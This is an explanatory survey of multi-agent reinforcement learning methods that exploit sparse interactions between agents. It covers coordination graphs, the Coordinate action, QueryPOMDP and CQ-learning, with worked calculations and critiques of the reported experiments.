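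The order in which agents drop out does affect the amount of computation. Suppose there are ten agents with four actions each, and one central agent has an edge to each of the other nine. If the outer agents drop out first, each compares only 16 combinations of its own action and the central agent's. If the central agent drops out first, it must consider all of the more than one million combinations of the ten agents' actions. Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, note that finding the best order is NP-complete, but that simple heuristics, such as starting with the agent that has the fewest neighbours, work well.

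Variable elimination always finds the best joint action, but when nearly every agent has an edge to every other, it takes a lot of computation in any elimination order. For such graphs, Kok and Vlassis described an approximate method called max-plus. Neighbours repeatedly send each other messages. Each message estimates, for each action of the receiver, the best payoff the sender's side of the graph can achieve. An agent adds up its incoming messages instead of going through every combination of its neighbours' actions. The result is exact if the graph has no cycles and approximate otherwise.

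Coordination graphs save memory as well as time. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), an agent needs $|A|^{d+1}$ entries instead of $|A|^n$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions per agent, $n$ is the number of agents, and $d$ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has. For ten agents with four actions and at most two neighbours each, that is 64 entries instead of 1,048,576.

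### Learning the values of the rules

Guestrin and colleagues computed the values from a known model of the environment. Sparse cooperative Q-learning, the general algorithm from Kok and Vlassis's 2004 paper, learns them from experience. The designer supplies the contexts, and the agents learn the value for each.

The agents involved in a rule divide its value equally. Agent $i$'s part of the team's Q-value is therefore

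$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_j \frac{\rho_j(s,a)}{n_j}$$

where the sum runs over the applicable rules that involve agent $i$, $\rho_j$ is the value of rule $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of agents in it. After each step, the agents use variable elimination to find the best joint action $a^*$ in the new state $s'$. Each then compares its old value with what it now expects, and each rule changes by the combined error of the agents involved in it:

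$$\rho_j(s,a) \leftarrow \rho_j(s,a) + \alpha \sum_{i \in j} \left[ R_i(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a^*) - Q_i(s,a) \right]$$

Suppose that Robots 2 and 3 are at a doorway and share a rule with a value of 10, so each has a value of 5. Robot 1 is alone, with an individual rule worth 4. All three move and receive $-1$ each. In the new state, Robots 1 and 2 have to coordinate, and their best joint action has a rule worth 12, or 6 each. Robot 3 is now alone, and its best action is worth 8. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ again, the errors are:

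- Robot 1: $-1 + 0.9 \times 6 - 4 = 0.4$
- Robot 2: $-1 + 0.9 \times 6 - 5 = -0.6$
- Robot 3: $-1 + 0.9 \times 8 - 5 = 1.2$

The value of Robot 1's rule rises to 4.04. The value of the rule that Robots 2 and 3 share rises by a tenth of their combined error, to 10.06. The total rises from 14 to 14.1, as it would under ordinary Q-learning on the joint state. The same formula applies even though Robot 2 has changed partners between the two states, so the algorithm no longer needs separate rules for crossings.

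Robot 1's error does not affect the rule for the doorway. Kok and Vlassis contrasted this with an earlier method by Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, which corrects every agent's values by the error of the whole team. With that method, a collision at one end of a building changes what robots at the other end have learned about their own moves. Using local errors is an advantage when different groups have to coordinate separately.

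### Two predators and one prey

Kok and Vlassis tested the algorithm on a 10 × 10 grid that wraps around at the edges, where two predators hunt one prey. Each predator can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. The prey stays put with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves to a random free neighbouring cell. To catch it, both predators must be next to it, and exactly one of them must move onto its cell. Each then receives a reward of 37.5. Predators that collide lose 50 each, and a predator that moves onto the prey without support loses 5. After either mistake, the predators restart at random positions. On all remaining steps, each predator loses 0.5.

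The two predators can be in 99 × 98 = 9,702 joint states relative to the prey. Kok and Vlassis marked 1,248 of them, about 13%, as coordinated. These are the states in which the predators are within two horizontal or vertical steps of each other, or both are within two such steps of the prey. The choice makes sense because two predators can reach the same cell in one move only if they are at most two steps apart.

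In the coordinated states, the rules cover all 25 joint actions, which gives 31,200 rules. In the uncoordinated states, each predator ignores the other's action and position, so it needs only 495 rules, one for each combination of 99 prey positions and five actions. If the predators had ignored only each other's actions, there would have been 8,454 uncoordinated states instead of 99, and 115,740 values in total instead of 32,190.

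All the rules started at 75, the largest reward an episode can end with, so that untried actions would look attractive. Training lasted 500,000 episodes, and Kok and Vlassis repeated it ten times. Every 500 episodes, they tested the current policy without exploration from 100 fixed starting positions. The table shows the results at the end of training.

| Method | Average capture time (steps) | Q-values |
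|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 16.86 | 97,020 |
| Hand-written policy | 14.43 | None |
| Sparse cooperative Q-learning | 13.14 | 32,190 |
| Joint learners | 12.87 | 242,550 |

The sparse method came within 2% of the joint learners' capture time with about an eighth as many values, and it learned faster because it had fewer combinations to try. It also beat the hand-written policy, in which both predators approach the prey, wait for each other, and then use a fixed convention to decide which one moves in.

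The independent learners improved quickly at first but never settled on a policy. In this experiment they could see both the prey and the other predator, so the cause was not a lack of information about positions. They ignored only the other predator's action. When both predators are next to the prey and one moves onto it, they capture the prey if the other stays put and collide if the other moves in too. An independent learner records both outcomes in the same entry.

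This entry is unstable because the better choice depends on how often the other predator moves in. Moving in is better than waiting only if the other predator does so less than about 30% of the time, according to a rough calculation that counts only immediate rewards and assumes the prey stays where it is. Each predator's behavior changes as it learns, so the better choice for the other can flip. The learning rate of 0.3 adds to the instability. Ignoring later rewards, a single collision, perhaps caused by a random exploratory move, lowers an entry of 37.5 to about 11. The sparse method and the joint learners avoid the problem because they have separate entries for the capture and the collision.

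Sharing values without learning joint actions did not help either. Kok and Vlassis tried a method in which each predator learns from the average of both predators' values. Its capture time oscillated around 33.25 steps, about twice that of the independent learners. Because the predators influenced each other's values everywhere, one predator's poor exploratory move could discourage the other from a good action even when they were far apart.

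Kok and Vlassis attributed the remaining gap of 0.27 steps to the states they had left out. Distant predators might also gain from coordinating, for instance by approaching the prey from different sides, but adding rules for those states would slow learning. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and it leaves open whether distant predators need to choose their actions together or only need to see each other. Training the version with 8,454 uncoordinated states would help answer this, because its predators always see each other but learn joint actions only at close range.

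### Who supplies the structure

Learning cannot make up for a coordination state that the designer wrongly left out, because the update changes the values of existing rules but never adds a rule. Suppose the designer had left out the states next to the prey. Each predator would have a single entry for moving onto the prey from a given side, and both captures and collisions would update that entry, so more training would not separate the two outcomes.

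Marking a state as coordinated when it need not be does less harm than leaving out a state that requires coordination. The agents eventually learn that the other's action makes no difference there, but they have to store and learn 25 entries where a predator could have used its individual rules. A cautious designer will therefore include doubtful states unless they make the table too large to learn.

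Someone who knows the task well can often write good rules. In *Multi-robot decision making using coordination graphs*, Kok, Spaan and Vlassis wrote the rules for simulated robot soccer and set their values by hand. Their program gives each player a role based on the situation, such as passer or receiver, and edges connect the players with these roles. One rule rewards a pass only if the path is clear and the receiver is already moving to where the ball will go. Without such rules, a teammate would start running only after seeing the ball change speed. *Non-communicative multi-robot coordination in dynamic environments* (Kok, Spaan and Vlassis, 2005) reports that the team using this method won the 2003 RoboCup world championship.

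Kok and Vlassis hoped that agents would one day learn the coordination requirements themselves, but their 2006 article assumed a graph fixed in advance. Later researchers developed methods for learning the requirements, though some current work still fixes the graph in advance. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses a graph with an edge between every pair of agents. This ensures that no pair is missing, but it gives up the idea that most agents can ignore each other most of the time, and ten agents have 45 edges in every state. The method stays manageable because all the pairs share the same learned value functions and the agents choose their actions by approximate message passing.

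In *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026) replaced the human designer with a small language model. The model reads short descriptions of what each agent observes and estimates how strongly each pair of agents should coordinate. A neural network uses these estimates to combine the agents' observations before they learn with QMIX, a standard method that builds a team value from individual values. With the best language model, this approach earned higher rewards than all five comparison methods, including independent learning and plain QMIX, in three of four simulated tasks.

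Poor graphs hurt performance, however. In a task where agents push a heavy object together, independent learners scored −10.9 and plain QMIX −12.8, but agents with graphs from the smallest language model scored −19.0. In a task where each of two agents knows only the other's destination, the corresponding scores were −37.0, −29.9 and −45.1. Even with the best language model's graphs, agents scored only −34.4 in that task. Gupta and colleagues describe this as second place, but by their own figures it is third, behind plain QMIX and a method with a fixed graph. Since their agents also learn with QMIX, the comparison suggests that they would have done better in this task without the supplied graph.

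## Learning when to check on other agents

A supplied graph can be no more accurate than its source, so it would be better for agents to learn where they need to coordinate. Melo and Veloso proposed a way to do this in 2009 and tested it on their ten maps in 2011. In their method, checking on another agent is an action that loses the agent a little reward, so ordinary trial and error should teach a robot to check on the other robot near the doorway and not elsewhere.

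The penalty for looking is essential because a robot that always knows the joint state can do at least as well as one that knows it only sometimes. Without the penalty, the robot's behaviour would not show where the information matters.

### The Coordinate action

Each robot has its usual four moves and a fifth action called Coordinate, which has two steps. In the perception step, the robot tries to find out the other robot's local state, for instance with a camera or by asking over the radio. This can fail, for example when the other robot is out of view. In the coordinating step, the robot picks one of its four moves, using the other robot's position if it knows it. Coordinate carries a penalty in reward but takes no extra time, because both steps happen within one time step.

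The robot keeps two Q-tables. Its individual table $Q_k(s_k,a_k)$ has an entry for each of the five actions in each of its own local states. Its interaction table $Q^I_k(s,a_k)$ has entries for the four moves in joint states. One round of learning goes as follows:

1. The robot picks one of the five actions from its individual table, with some exploration.
2. If it picks Coordinate and sees the other robot, it makes the move with the highest value in the interaction table. If it sees nothing, it makes the best ordinary move in its individual table.
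3. It receives its reward, minus the price if it checked, and observes its new local state.
4. If it saw the other robot, it updates the interaction table's entry for the move it made. It always updates the individual table's entry for the action it picked, so after a check it updates the entry for Coordinate and not the one for the move.

For example, Robot 1 stands beside the doorway and checks, which incurs a penalty of 0.1, and sees Robot 2 on the opposite side. Robot 1's interaction table has values of 2 for entering and 9 for stepping back, so it steps back into a cell whose highest individual entry is 10. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the target is $-0.1 + 0.95 \times 10 = 9.4$. The interaction entry for stepping back rises from 9 to 9.04. If the individual entry for Coordinate was 8.6, it rises to 8.68.

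The value of the next state comes from the individual table in both updates. The values that the interaction table should converge to are therefore

$$Q^I_k(s,a_k) = R_k(s,a_k) + \gamma \sum_{s'_k} T_k(s_k,a_k,s'_k)\, \max_{b} Q_k(s'_k,b)$$

where $b$ ranges over the four ordinary moves. No interaction entry depends on any other, so the table needs entries only for joint states in which the robot has actually seen the other one. In the doorway problem, a robot that sees the other only in the nine joint states of the interaction area needs 36 interaction entries and 105 individual ones. A joint learner that chooses only its own action needs 1,764. Melo and Veloso expected the algorithm to need about as much experience as learning the individual table alone.

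However, the interaction table covers only one step ahead. A robot can use it to learn not to enter the doorway now, but the value used for the next cell does not depend on where the other robot will be. The table therefore cannot represent a manoeuvre that takes several coordinated steps.

The robots also see each other's positions but not each other's choices. Each learns the best response to what the other has usually done in the same joint state. Melo and Veloso compared this with fictitious play, a process from game theory in which each player responds to the others' average past behaviour. The approach works if one robot tends to go and the other to give way, because each habit reinforces the other. They warned that the algorithm may do poorly where agents need to know each other's actions, and they did not prove that it converges.

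### When a check is worth its price

If each check carries a penalty of 0.1 and a collision carries a penalty of 20, a check is worthwhile when its probability of averting a collision is above 0.1/20 = 0.005. If perception works only 80% of the time, the collision risk must exceed 0.00625. With a penalty of 1 per check and perception that always works, the threshold would be 0.05.

This calculation ignores the cost of getting out of the way. On Map 1, which has the layout of the doorway problem, reaching the goal is worth about 12 to a robot, and each step of delay reduces that by 5%, or 0.6. Suppose Robot 1 is beside the doorway, and there is a probability $q$ that Robot 2 is opposite and about to enter. Robot 1 has three options:

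- Enter without checking. The expected loss is 12.8 if Robot 2 is there, or $12.8q$ overall.
- Wait one step without checking, which costs 0.6.
- Check, and wait only if Robot 2 is there, which costs $0.1 + 0.6q$.

Checking is the best option when $q$ is between about 0.8% and 83%. Below that range, the risk is too small to bother about. Above it, Robot 2 is so likely to be there that Robot 1 might as well wait without looking. The range narrows as the price rises:

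| Price of a check | Enter without checking if $q$ is below | Wait without checking if $q$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Once the penalty for checking exceeds about 0.57, checking is never worthwhile, and the robot either always enters or always waits. The example assumes, for simplicity, that a single step of waiting is enough, but it shows that too high a penalty can make robots wait unnecessarily as well as enter when it is unsafe.

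A learning robot does not know $q$ at each moment. It decides whether to check on the other robot based only on its own position, so the decision depends on how often the other robot has been in the way when the learner was in that cell.

### Results on ten maps

Melo and Veloso set the penalty for coordinating at 0.1 and trained robots for between 10,000 and 500,000 steps, depending on the map. They compared three kinds of learner. The first learned alone and encountered other robots only during testing. The second learned with the others present but saw only its own position. The third also had the Coordinate action. They tested each learner in 1,000 trials of 250 steps. The table shows six of the maps, including the four-robot Map 4.

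| Map | Crashes per trial: trained alone | Trained together | With Coordinate | Reward: trained alone | Trained together | With Coordinate | Full-information reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.000 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 12.1 |
| Map 2 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| Map 3 | 0.303 | 0.261 | 0.000 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 13.8 |
| Map 4 | 1.911 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 16.4 |
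| CMU | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.000 | −1.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| ISR | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.4 |

The reference is the best joint policy from Melo and Veloso's planning experiments. It is only a rough comparison, because the learners worked under different conditions. On the Pentagon map, the robots with Coordinate scored 16.6, slightly above the reference's 16.0.

Map 2 is the clearest success. The robots stopped crashing and both reached their goals, although they took 17.5 steps instead of about 13. Their reward was more than double that of robots that trained together without checking. On the CIT map, where the robots never get in each other's way, the reward was 11.11 against a reference of 11.13. Checking at every step would have lowered the reward by about 2, so the robots had evidently learned not to check there.

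Map 4 shows why crash counts can mislead. The robots that trained together without checking had no crashes because they had become so cautious that they did not reach their goals within 250 steps.

### Robots that give up their goals

On Maps 1, 3, 4 and CMU, the robots with Coordinate also avoided crashes partly by staying away, and only one robot reached its goal. The rewards, which appear to be averages per robot, are consistent with this. They are roughly half the reference on the two-robot maps and a quarter on Map 4.

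On these maps, the robots sacrificed a goal instead of coordinating, which looks more like a failure of learning than the sensible trade-off Melo and Veloso took it to be. They concluded that coordinating would have lost the robots too much reward, but even a robot that checked at every step forever would lose at most 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2 in discounted reward. Reaching the goal is worth about 12 on Map 1 and 2.8 on CMU, where the goals are farthest away, so giving it up loses more reward than it saves on all four maps.

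Too little training may be part of the cause. Maps 1 and 3 had only 10,000 learning steps, while Map 2 had 100,000. The CMU map, which has 17,689 joint states, had 200,000 steps, but the learning rate fell to a tenth of its value every 20,000 steps. After 60,000 steps it was 0.0001, so the robots learned almost nothing from the remaining steps.

The way the algorithm handles a failed check could also contribute. Seeing nobody can mean the doorway is free, but the robot then falls back on its individual table, where past collisions have lowered the value for entering. If it enters safely anyway, it updates the value for Coordinate, and the value for entering stays low. A robot beside an empty doorway can therefore keep turning away. Longer training runs, or a separate entry for "checked and saw nobody", would help distinguish these explanations.

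### Who sets the price, and who decides what is visible

De Hauwere and colleagues objected that the algorithm solves the coordination problem "by deferring it to the active perception mechanism". By their account, perception in the original experiments relied on a predefined list of states in which coordination was necessary. The robot therefore learns from a successful check both where the other robot is and that the designer considers the place dangerous. In their own tests, a check succeeded only if another robot was less than two cells away, which gives a similar hint. A robot with a long-range camera would get no such hint and would have to learn which sightings matter.

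The result also depends on the penalties for collisions and checks. De Hauwere and colleagues noted that robots learn to check in the right places because the penalty for a collision is larger than the penalty for a check, and the designer sets both. Melo and Veloso varied the collision penalty and found, as expected, that a higher one widened the gap between robots that could check and robots that could not. They left varying the checking penalty for future work, so nobody knows how much their results would change if it were 0.01 or 1.

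Melo and Veloso defend the penalty for checking on the grounds that checking uses real resources and has limits, which an agent should take into account. This is convincing when the penalty represents something measurable, such as battery power or radio bandwidth. It is less convincing for their experiments, where they called the penalty "artificial" and added it to reveal the interaction areas. If checking uses no resources, the designer has to invent a penalty, and a poor choice distorts the agents' behaviour. De Hauwere and colleagues' CQ-learning avoids this parameter by detecting interactions from changes in reward.

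Early training can also involve many unnecessary checks. At first, the robot is as likely to choose Coordinate as any other action, and it must learn cell by cell that checking is pointless. In the large maze with 3,025 joint states, De Hauwere and colleagues found that robots checked very often in the early episodes and took a long time to stop.

Slides from VUB report other researchers' tests of the method. On the ISR map, it used about 51 states on average, eight more than an independent learner, and had 0.2 collisions per episode, half the independent learner's number. In the nine-cell maze, it matched joint-state learners in one set of runs, with 0.1 collisions and 4.0 steps. In another set, it had 1.8 collisions and took 10.3 steps. It ended that set with no joint states, which suggests that the robots never learned to check usefully. The settings must have differed between the two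 sets, since joint-state learners also slowed down, but only to 6.3 steps.

The method did worst on a map with a long bottleneck, averaging 167 steps compared with 23 for joint-state learners. Robots there have to coordinate before they enter the bottleneck, but a table with one-step lookahead gives them no incentive to do so. De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé (2011), in *Solving Delayed Coordination Problems in MAS*, pointed out that the method assumes the need for coordination shows up in the immediate reward.

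### More than two agents

The algorithm runs unchanged with more than two robots, but each check reveals the position of only one other robot, and the interaction table does not record which one. This is enough if robots meet in pairs. If three arrive at a crossroads together, a robot avoiding the one it sees may move into the path of the third.

A check could instead reveal every robot's position, but this would require a much larger table. On Map 4, seeing one other robot gives at most 256 joint states, while seeing all three gives 65,536. The table would stay small only if the robots rarely saw each other.

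Coordinating in pairs may often be enough. *Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2013) observes that in many applications an agent interacts with many others over time but usually needs to coordinate with only one or two at once. Its agents estimate how useful coordinating with each of the others would be. These estimates would fill a gap in Melo and Veloso's algorithm, which learns when to check on other agents but not which ones to check.

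### Planning when to ask

Agents with a model of the environment can work out in advance when a question is worth asking. *Exploiting Sparse Interactions for Optimizing Communication in Dec-MDPs* (Melo, Spaan and Witwicki, 2012) proposes a planning method for this called QueryPOMDP. At every step, the robot chooses a move and decides whether to ask the other robot for its position. Asking carries a penalty, and the answer may not arrive.

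To plan for one robot, the method assumes that the others follow the best joint policy for robots with full information. The robot can then treat them as a predictable part of its environment, so its problem becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the single-agent version of a Dec-POMDP. It keeps a probability for each position the other robot might be in, updates these probabilities at every step, and checks the other robot's position when the uncertainty matters. This improves on the Coordinate action, where the decision to check depends only on the robot's own cell, because a planning robot can skip the check if it has worked out that the other must already have passed.

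The assumption about the other robots is not quite true, because they also lack full information. Melo and colleagues argued that it is close enough when interactions are sparse, because the robots usually don't need the missing information and can ask for it when they do.

They first tried the method on the doorway problem, with random starting positions and the second robot's policy fixed. Adding up the query rates for all cells gives the average number of questions per trial:

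| | Questions are free | Each question costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves always succeed | 6.75 | 0.10 |
| Moves sometimes fail | 7.65 | 1.30 |

When questions carried no penalty, the robot asked one in every cell it passed through. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, it asked only near the doorway on its own side. It needed far fewer questions when moves always succeeded, presumably because the other robot's progress was then easier to predict.

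Melo and colleagues then tested pairs of robots on eight maps, with a penalty of 0.1 per question. Questions succeeded 80% of the time in the interaction areas and never outside them. For comparison, other robots asked on a fixed schedule or not at all. The table shows the average discounted reward on four maps.

| Map | Never ask | Ask every second step | Ask every step | QueryPOMDP | Full information, free |
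|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | −1.83 | −0.07 | 1.96 | 5.13 | 5.79 |
| Map 2 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 2.25 | 3.60 | 5.25 |
| Pentagon | 5.64 | 5.58 | 5.04 | 6.44 | 7.61 |
| CIT | 5.31 | 4.31 | 3.29 | 5.26 | 5.31 |

On Map 1, QueryPOMDP recovered about 91% of the reward that robots lose by never asking, and on Map 2 it recovered 62%. On CIT, which requires no coordination, asking at every step reduced reward by 2.02, almost exactly the total penalty for asking forever, while QueryPOMDP lost almost no reward.

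The fixed schedules are weak baselines, however. Robots following them were penalized for asking questions in places where no answer could arrive, and when they got no answer, they acted as if they were alone. A simple rule such as "ask only near the doorway" would have been a fairer comparison. The method also needs a correct model of the environment and the communication channel. Melo and colleagues tested only two robots at a time, and they could not say how quickly performance would decline as interactions became less sparse.

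The same trade-off applies to agents built on language models, because every message uses tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises sending a message only if the expected improvement in the receiver's task is worth more than the tokens. As with the robots, the difficult part is estimating that improvement beforehand.

One way to estimate how much a task requires communication is to remove the messages. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) tested this with agents that each controlled part of a simulated robot body and had trained with messages. Without messages, they lost no reward on one task. On a second they lost 19%, a drop within the normal variation between runs, and on a third their reward fell from 2,527 to 982. The test may overstate how much the third task requires communication, because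 the agents had learned to rely on messages and had no chance to learn without them.

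## Detecting interactions from changes in reward

A robot that has crossed a doorway many times on its own has learned what reward to expect from the move. If the reward becomes much lower once a second robot shares the building, the second robot is probably the reason. Several algorithms use such changes to work out where agents need to coordinate. They don't need the penalty for looking that the Coordinate action depends on, but they do need enough collisions to tell a real change from random variation.

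### Early methods

In *Utile Coordination* (2005), Kok, 't Hoen and colleagues let agents learn the coordination graph that a designer must supply in sparse cooperative Q-learning. Each agent keeps separate reward statistics for different states and actions of the other agents. In Kok and Vlassis's predator task, separate averages for captures and collisions would show that the two predators should choose their actions together when they are next to the prey, so the graph needs an edge between them.

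Nowé and colleagues point out that this approach works only for fully cooperative teams and requires every agent to observe the joint state all the time. The agents have fewer joint actions to learn about, but the number of joint states still grows exponentially.

Busoniu, De Schutter and Babuska (2005), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning with adaptive state focus*, had agents start with only the information a single agent would need. An agent whose learning fails to converge adds more of the state, such as the positions of others. This saves work when the extra information is unnecessary. However, failure to converge does not reliably show that an agent needs more information, since too high a learning rate can also cause it.

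In De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé's 2Observe (2009), a robot learns how close another robot has to be before it must take that robot into account. According to slides from VUB, it uses a generalized learning automaton, a small learner that turns sensor readings into a probability of treating the situation as risky. If the robot treats the situation as risky, it communicates with the other robot to avoid a collision on the next step. Otherwise, it follows its own Q-table. When De Hauwere and colleagues tested the Coordinate action, they took the two-cell range from this work.

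2Observe learns an area that moves with the robot, so a single rule covers the whole map. That rule can flag two robots on opposite sides of a wall as a risk, and it does not depend on whether their routes ever cross. Coordinating Q-learning (CQ-learning) instead learns a list of specific joint states.

### How CQ-learning works

De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé introduced CQ-learning in *Learning Multi-Agent State Space Representations* (2010). Each robot first learns the task alone, which gives it a table of individual Q-values and an expected reward for every local state and action. The robots then share the environment, and each one proceeds as follows:

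1. It acts on its own position and stores its recent rewards for each local state and action.
2. It runs a statistical test to compare these rewards with the expected one. If they differ, it marks its local state.
3. In a marked state, it also records where the other robot is, sorts its new rewards by that position, and tests each group.
4. If a group differs from the expected reward, it adds that one joint state to its table as dangerous. The other positions that it has tested count as safe.
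5. From then on, it checks the other robot's position only in marked states. In a dangerous joint state it uses separate Q-values, and everywhere else it uses its individual ones.

The test is Student's t-test, which compares a difference in averages with the amount of random variation in the data:

$$t = \frac{\bar r - \mu}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the $n$ recent rewards, $\mu$ is the expected reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the recent rewards. The further $t$ is from zero, the less likely it is that chance explains the difference.

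VUB's slides illustrate the procedure with a state whose expected reward is 20. With another agent around, the rewards are 10, 19, 9, 20 and 20, which average 15.6. This gives a $t$ of −1.76, but the threshold for 99% certainty with five rewards is ±4.60, so the agent would not mark the state. If the same pattern continued for 20 rewards, $t$ would be −3.83 and the threshold ±2.86, so the agent would mark it. This is why Kujirai (2019), in *Greedy Action Selection and Pessimistic Q-value Updating in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran the test only after collecting at least 20 rewards.

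Sorting the rewards by the other agent's state makes the cause much easier to find. In the slides, the rewards are 10, 9 and 10 when the other agent is in one state, and 19 or 20 when it is in either of two others. For the low group, $t$ is −31, far beyond the threshold of 9.92 for three rewards. The agent therefore adds only the joint state with the low rewards.

The robot updates the Q-values for dangerous joint states the way Melo and Veloso's method updates its interaction table, taking the value of the next state from its individual table. In the version with pretraining, the individual values no longer change.

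### At the tunnel entrance

TunnelToGoal is a map with 25 cells on which two robots must pass through the same tunnel to a shared goal. If both take the shortest route, they collide at the entrance. In Kujirai's version, the penalty is 1 for an ordinary move, 10 for a collision, and 0 for reaching the goal. A collision leaves both robots where they were.

Suppose Robot 1 is in cell A beside the entrance. When it trained alone, entering the tunnel always brought a reward of −1. Now 8 of its last 20 attempts have ended in a collision with Robot 2, so the average reward is −4.6 and $t$ is −3.56. Robot 1 marks cell A and starts to record Robot 2's position. It finds that every collision happens when Robot 2 is in cell B, on the other side of the entrance, so it adds the joint state (A,B) with four new Q-values.

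With $\gamma = 0.9$, cell A has an individual value of −4.10, and the cell behind it, seven moves from the goal, has a value of −4.69. If Robot 2 always enters, the new Q-values approach:

- for entering, $-10 + 0.9 \times (-4.10) = -13.7$;
- for stepping back, $-1 + 0.9 \times (-4.69) = -5.2$.

Robot 1 therefore learns to step back when Robot 2 is in cell B and to go straight in when it isn't. Robot 2 also marks its side of the entrance, so, as with the Coordinate action, which robot gives way depends on the habits they learn rather than on the statistical test.

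### How much it gains

De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé tested CQ-learning in gridworlds in 2010 and found that it outperformed both independent and joint learners. On large maps, such comparisons mainly measure how fast joint learners learn, since with enough experience they should do at least as well as CQ-learning. On a map with 133 cells, a joint-state learner has a table of 70,756 entries. Kujirai found that 10,000 episodes were too few for this learner to find the best policy, and that independent learners did better over the same number of episodes.

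Pretraining gives CQ-learning a further advantage, because its robots already know the way to their goals when they start learning together. A later version helps separate this effect from that of detection. De Hauwere and colleagues (2011) let the robots learn together from the start. Each robot permanently stores its first 60 rewards for a local state and action, and compares them with the latest 60. The early rewards can stand in for those of a robot alone because robots that still move more or less at random rarely meet. VUB's slides report both versions on two of the mazes:

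| Learner | 9 cells: states | Collisions | Steps | 43 cells: states | Collisions | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 | 2.7 | 22.2 | 43 | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| Joint state, own action | 81 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1,849 | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| CQ-learning, pretrained | 10.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 49.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| CQ-learning, no pretraining | 10.9 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 49.9 | 0.1 | 6.0 |

Without pretraining, CQ-learning no longer beats the joint-state learners. It ties with them in the small maze and is slightly slower in the larger one. Its advantage over independent learners remains large, so pretraining cannot explain it. CQ-learning also still needs only about 50 states, compared with 1,849 for the joint-state learners.

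Kujirai gave the other learners 20,000 episodes, to match the 10,000 that CQ-learning agents trained alone and the 10,000 they trained together. On five mazes, CQ-learning's routes were never the shortest and ranked second only once. However, the ranking included three modified versions of CQ-learning, so it is harsher than a comparison with only independent and joint learners.

Two changes made the most difference. Kujirai let robots make random moves only in the dangerous joint states, because elsewhere they already know the way. Kujirai also took the value of the next state from the joint table whenever that state was on the list of dangerous ones too. CQ-learning assumes that a robot that has avoided a collision can carry on as if it were alone, but the other robot is still nearby and may get in the way again.

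With both changes, the robots had the shortest routes in four of the five mazes. The first change alone made the results unstable, because robots avoided one collision and then walked greedily into another. The second alone helped little on the 133-cell map, where a single detour is enough to let the other robot pass. On a tunnel map with three robots, every method was far from the best possible result. The robots met so often at the entrance that their interactions were no longer sparse.

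Pretraining takes a lot of exploration. A robot that only has to follow the shortest route needs accurate values along that route, but CQ-learning needs an expected reward for every action in every cell, including those on possible detours. Kujirai's robots made random moves 80% of the time while training alone. The task must also make sense for one robot. If a box is too heavy for a single robot to move, there is no obvious reward to compare with, so a designer has to invent a solo version.

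### False alarms

A test at 99% certainty wrongly reports a change in 1% of the cases where nothing has changed. If a robot tests each cell of the 133-cell map once, it marks about 1.3 of them by chance. The real number could be higher, because the robot tests each of its four actions separately in every cell and repeats the tests as new rewards come in. One round of 532 tests gives about 5.3 false alarms.

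This calculation assumes that rewards vary at random, but in De Hauwere and colleagues' experiments, the same move always had the same result away from collisions. Unnecessary marks came from exploration instead. Sometimes a robot made a random move off its usual route and collided with another robot in a place where the two would normally never meet. The collision was real, but learning to avoid it there was of little use.

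De Hauwere and colleagues dealt with this by giving each dangerous joint state a confidence value, which rises when the joint state occurs and falls when the robot is in the same cell but the other robot is elsewhere. If the value drops too low, the robot deletes the joint state and acts alone in that cell again. In the tunnel with three robots, the number of states therefore rose and fell during training, but the ones that lasted were around the entrance, where collisions were most likely.

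A false alarm does little damage. The robot learns four unnecessary values and sometimes looks at another robot when it doesn't need to. Deleting a rare but dangerous joint state does more damage, and this can happen because the confidence value depends on how often a joint state occurs, not on how bad a collision there would be.

### Missed interactions

The t-test has a similar blind spot. Suppose every ordinary move costs the same, every collision costs the same larger amount, and a share $p$ of the last $n$ attempts ended in a collision. Then

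$$|t| = \sqrt{\frac{(n-1)\,p}{1-p}}$$

A crash that destroys both robots is no easier to detect than one that scratches the paint, because a bigger penalty increases the variation in the rewards as much as it lowers their average.

For the t-test to detect collisions at 99% certainty, a robot that stores 20 rewards needs to see seven collisions among them, or 35% of its attempts. A robot that stores 60 also needs to see seven, or about 12%. Storing more rewards lets a robot detect rarer collisions, but collecting them takes longer. Both robots will usually miss a collision that happens once in 50 attempts. Yet in Melo and Veloso's experiments, a check was worthwhile whenever it had more than a 0.5% chance of preventing a collision. The t-test is therefore much better suited to places where robots collide regularly, such as a shared tunnel, than to places where collisions are rare but serious.

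Exploration can also hide an interaction. If a robot makes a random move just before a collision, it avoids the penalty and misses a piece of evidence that the interaction exists. Kujirai removed random moves outside the dangerous joint states partly for this reason.

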